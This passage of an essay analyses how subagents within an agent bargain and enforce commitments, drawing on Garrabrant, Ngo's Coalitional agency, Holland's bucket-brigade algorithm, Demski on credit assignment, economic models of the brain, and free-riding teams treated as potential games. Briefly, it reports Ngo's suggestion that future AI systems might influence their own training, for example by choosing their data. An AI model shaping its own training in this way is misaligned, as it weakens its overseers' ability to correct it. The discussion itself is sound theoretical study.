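This breaks the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which says that the choice between two options should not depend on an outcome that might have happened instead. Garrabrant rejects the axiom. But the deal needs enforcement, because once the grant has fallen through, the wish to finish the book would do better to reopen the bargaining. Early mornings are worth 3 to it and late ones only 1. Each wish must also know what the options are worth to the other, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

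Bargaining is simpler if the parties can pay each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that if both have enough of some common resource to pay for any change, Nash bargaining amounts to maximising the total surplus and splitting it equally. This is close to the Coase theorem. But if effort is hidden and all the output stays in the team, fixed payments let two partners divide their surplus of 0.75 however they like but don't increase it.

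### Promises with nobody to enforce them

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* deals with enforcement most directly. He starts from three assumptions:

- An agent's goals act like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests.
- The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they develop.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

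Ngo calls these assumptions "by no means obvious". One objection he considers is that gradient descent may change a network's goals without those goals having any influence on the change. He replies that future AI systems might influence their own training, for example by choosing the data.

He also asks what would make an agreement binding when nobody outside the agent enforces it. A later version of the agent may be under great pressure to break a promise that an earlier, less knowledgeable version made. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep its present ones. Many agents might therefore settle on keeping commitments, because each version gains if they all do. He presents this as an idea to investigate.

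Self-trust of this kind works best when everyone can see that a subagent has broken a promise. The others can easily see when a subagent vetoes a plan it promised not to veto, but if it promised to try hard and then eases off, they see only a disappointing result that might be bad luck.

Ngo worries that a coalition in which every subagent has a say in every decision will become as dysfunctional as an ageing organisation. One remedy he suggests is clear boundaries between the subagents' responsibilities. These boundaries could also make it easier to see which subagent did what, much as two people who throw boxes onto one pile can tell their boxes apart if each paints theirs a different colour.

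### An economy inside a program

In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland began building programs in which small rules paid one another for services. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes Holland's method, the bucket-brigade algorithm. A rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it to the rule that had activated it, which did the same. The program made the payments, so enforcing them was not a problem.

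The obstacle was measurement. Some rules became "parasites", which collected payments for activating useful rules without contributing anything. Suppose that a useful rule earns 10 and pays 5 to whichever rule activated it. A parasite that activates it first collects the 5, even if another rule would have done so anyway. A difference reward would give the parasite nothing, but the paying rule would have to compute what would have happened without the parasite, and these rules were tiny fragments of a program.

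A rival group of researchers stopped assigning credit to single rules and let whole sets of rules survive or die out together. Demski compares Holland's method to a company that promotes and fires individuals, and the rival method to customers choosing between companies. The rival method doesn't need to attribute output to individual rules, because a set full of parasites should lose to a better one. But it requires many competing sets, and a single agent usually has only one collection of parts.

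Demski regards backpropagation as the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. More generally, he thinks assigning credit requires a model of how the parts produce the result. A company whose profits fall can find the cause because it has some understanding of its sales, product quality and production costs. He suspects that learning to act always requires either such a model or assumptions that play the same role, though he labels the later part of his essay speculative. If he is right, the subagents' problem is partly a lack of knowledge, which better bargaining alone won't solve.

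### The brain as an organisation

Economists have also modelled the brain as an organisation with internal conflicts. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) divides it into two systems, one of which has information that the other lacks. The systems may also have different time horizons, or one may produce stronger desires for things than their real value justifies.

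When the systems differ in how far ahead they look, the uninformed system requires the other to work more today if it wants to consume more today. For example, suppose the uninformed system can't tell whether a treat is worth 6 or 3 to the other system. If treats require no work, the other system will always ask for one. If each treat requires extra work with a disutility of 4, it will ask only when the treat is worth 6. When the conflict is about wanting things too strongly, Brocas and Carrillo found that the best rule is a cap on consumption.

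*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) added a coordinator that divides limited resources among brain systems doing different tasks. Each system has private information about its needs, so it may gain by requesting too much. The best rule caps a system's resources at a level that falls as the other system requests more. For instance, a coordinator with 10 units might give the conversation system up to 8 when driving is easy but only 5 when driving is hard.

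Both models involve hidden facts, whereas the lifters hide their effort. Both models also assume that one party can impose rules on the others, so they do not address how equals could enforce a bargain. The conflicts in the models are based on evidence from neuroscience, but the rules are those that would be best under the models' assumptions, which is not evidence that brains follow them.

### A team that behaves like one agent

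Subagents that fail to reach an efficient deal may still look like a single consistent agent from outside. This can be derived from the team model, though it appears in none of the essays on coalitions.

If n members share output equally, member i receives

x(a)/n − cᵢ(aᵢ),

where cᵢ is his cost of effort. Now consider a single function for the whole team:

Φ(a) = x(a)/n − (c₁(a₁) + … + cₙ(aₙ)).

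When one member changes his effort, the others' costs stay the same, so his payoff and Φ change by the same amount. Game theorists call a function like Φ a potential. Any efforts that maximise Φ are therefore an equilibrium. Every equilibrium also maximises Φ if costs and output are smooth, costs are convex and output is concave (roughly, extra effort never becomes less tiring or more productive as effort increases).

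An efficient team would maximise x(a) minus the same costs. The actual team behaves like a single agent that bears all its members' effort costs but values output at only 1/n of its worth. In the running example, each of the ten members gives effort 0.1, as such an agent would choose. For the lifters, Φ is 10 if both work, 15 if one does and 30 if neither does, so neither works.

Such a team can be coherent. Ten equal partners would turn down a job that pays $90 and costs one member $10 of effort, because that member's share would be only $9. They would turn it down whatever other jobs they had seen, so no series of offers could make their choices cycle, but they would lose $80 between them each time. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a group which leaves no mutual gains untaken must maximise a utility function. The converse is false, because this team maximises one and still leaves $80 of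 mutual gains untaken.

Fixed unequal shares give a similar result. If member i receives a share sᵢ, the team maximises output minus the sum of cᵢ/sᵢ, so it gives output full weight but multiplies each member's cost by 1/sᵢ. With a 90–10 split, the cost to the member with the larger share is multiplied by about 1.1, and the cost to the other member by 10.

An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether they came from a team of free riders or from one agent that cared little about output. Changing the number of members or their shares would reveal the difference.

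The resemblance doesn't hold when pay isn't a fixed share of output. If one partner gets 90 per cent of any extra output up to a certain level and 10 per cent beyond it, the team acts as if his costs were about 1.1 times their true size when output is low and 10 times when it is high. So no fixed trade-off between output and effort describes the team's behaviour. Under a group penalty, that behaviour depends on what the members expect of one another.

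It also breaks down when luck affects output and the members punish shortfalls. A team may work hard one month and hardly at all the next, even though the work hasn't changed. *Why Subagents?* handles dependence on the past by splitting one situation into several, so that "after a bad month" counts as a separate situation. That restores consistency, but an observer who doesn't know the history can no longer predict the team's choices.

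A team can waste work when its membership changes. Suppose a job has two stages, each costing one member $10, and pays $60 when both are complete. In a pair, each member's share is $30, so one does the first stage and expects the other to do the second. If eight more members join in between, each share drops to $6, which is less than the second stage costs, and nobody will finish the job. An agent that always valued output at the same rate would have either finished the job or never started it.
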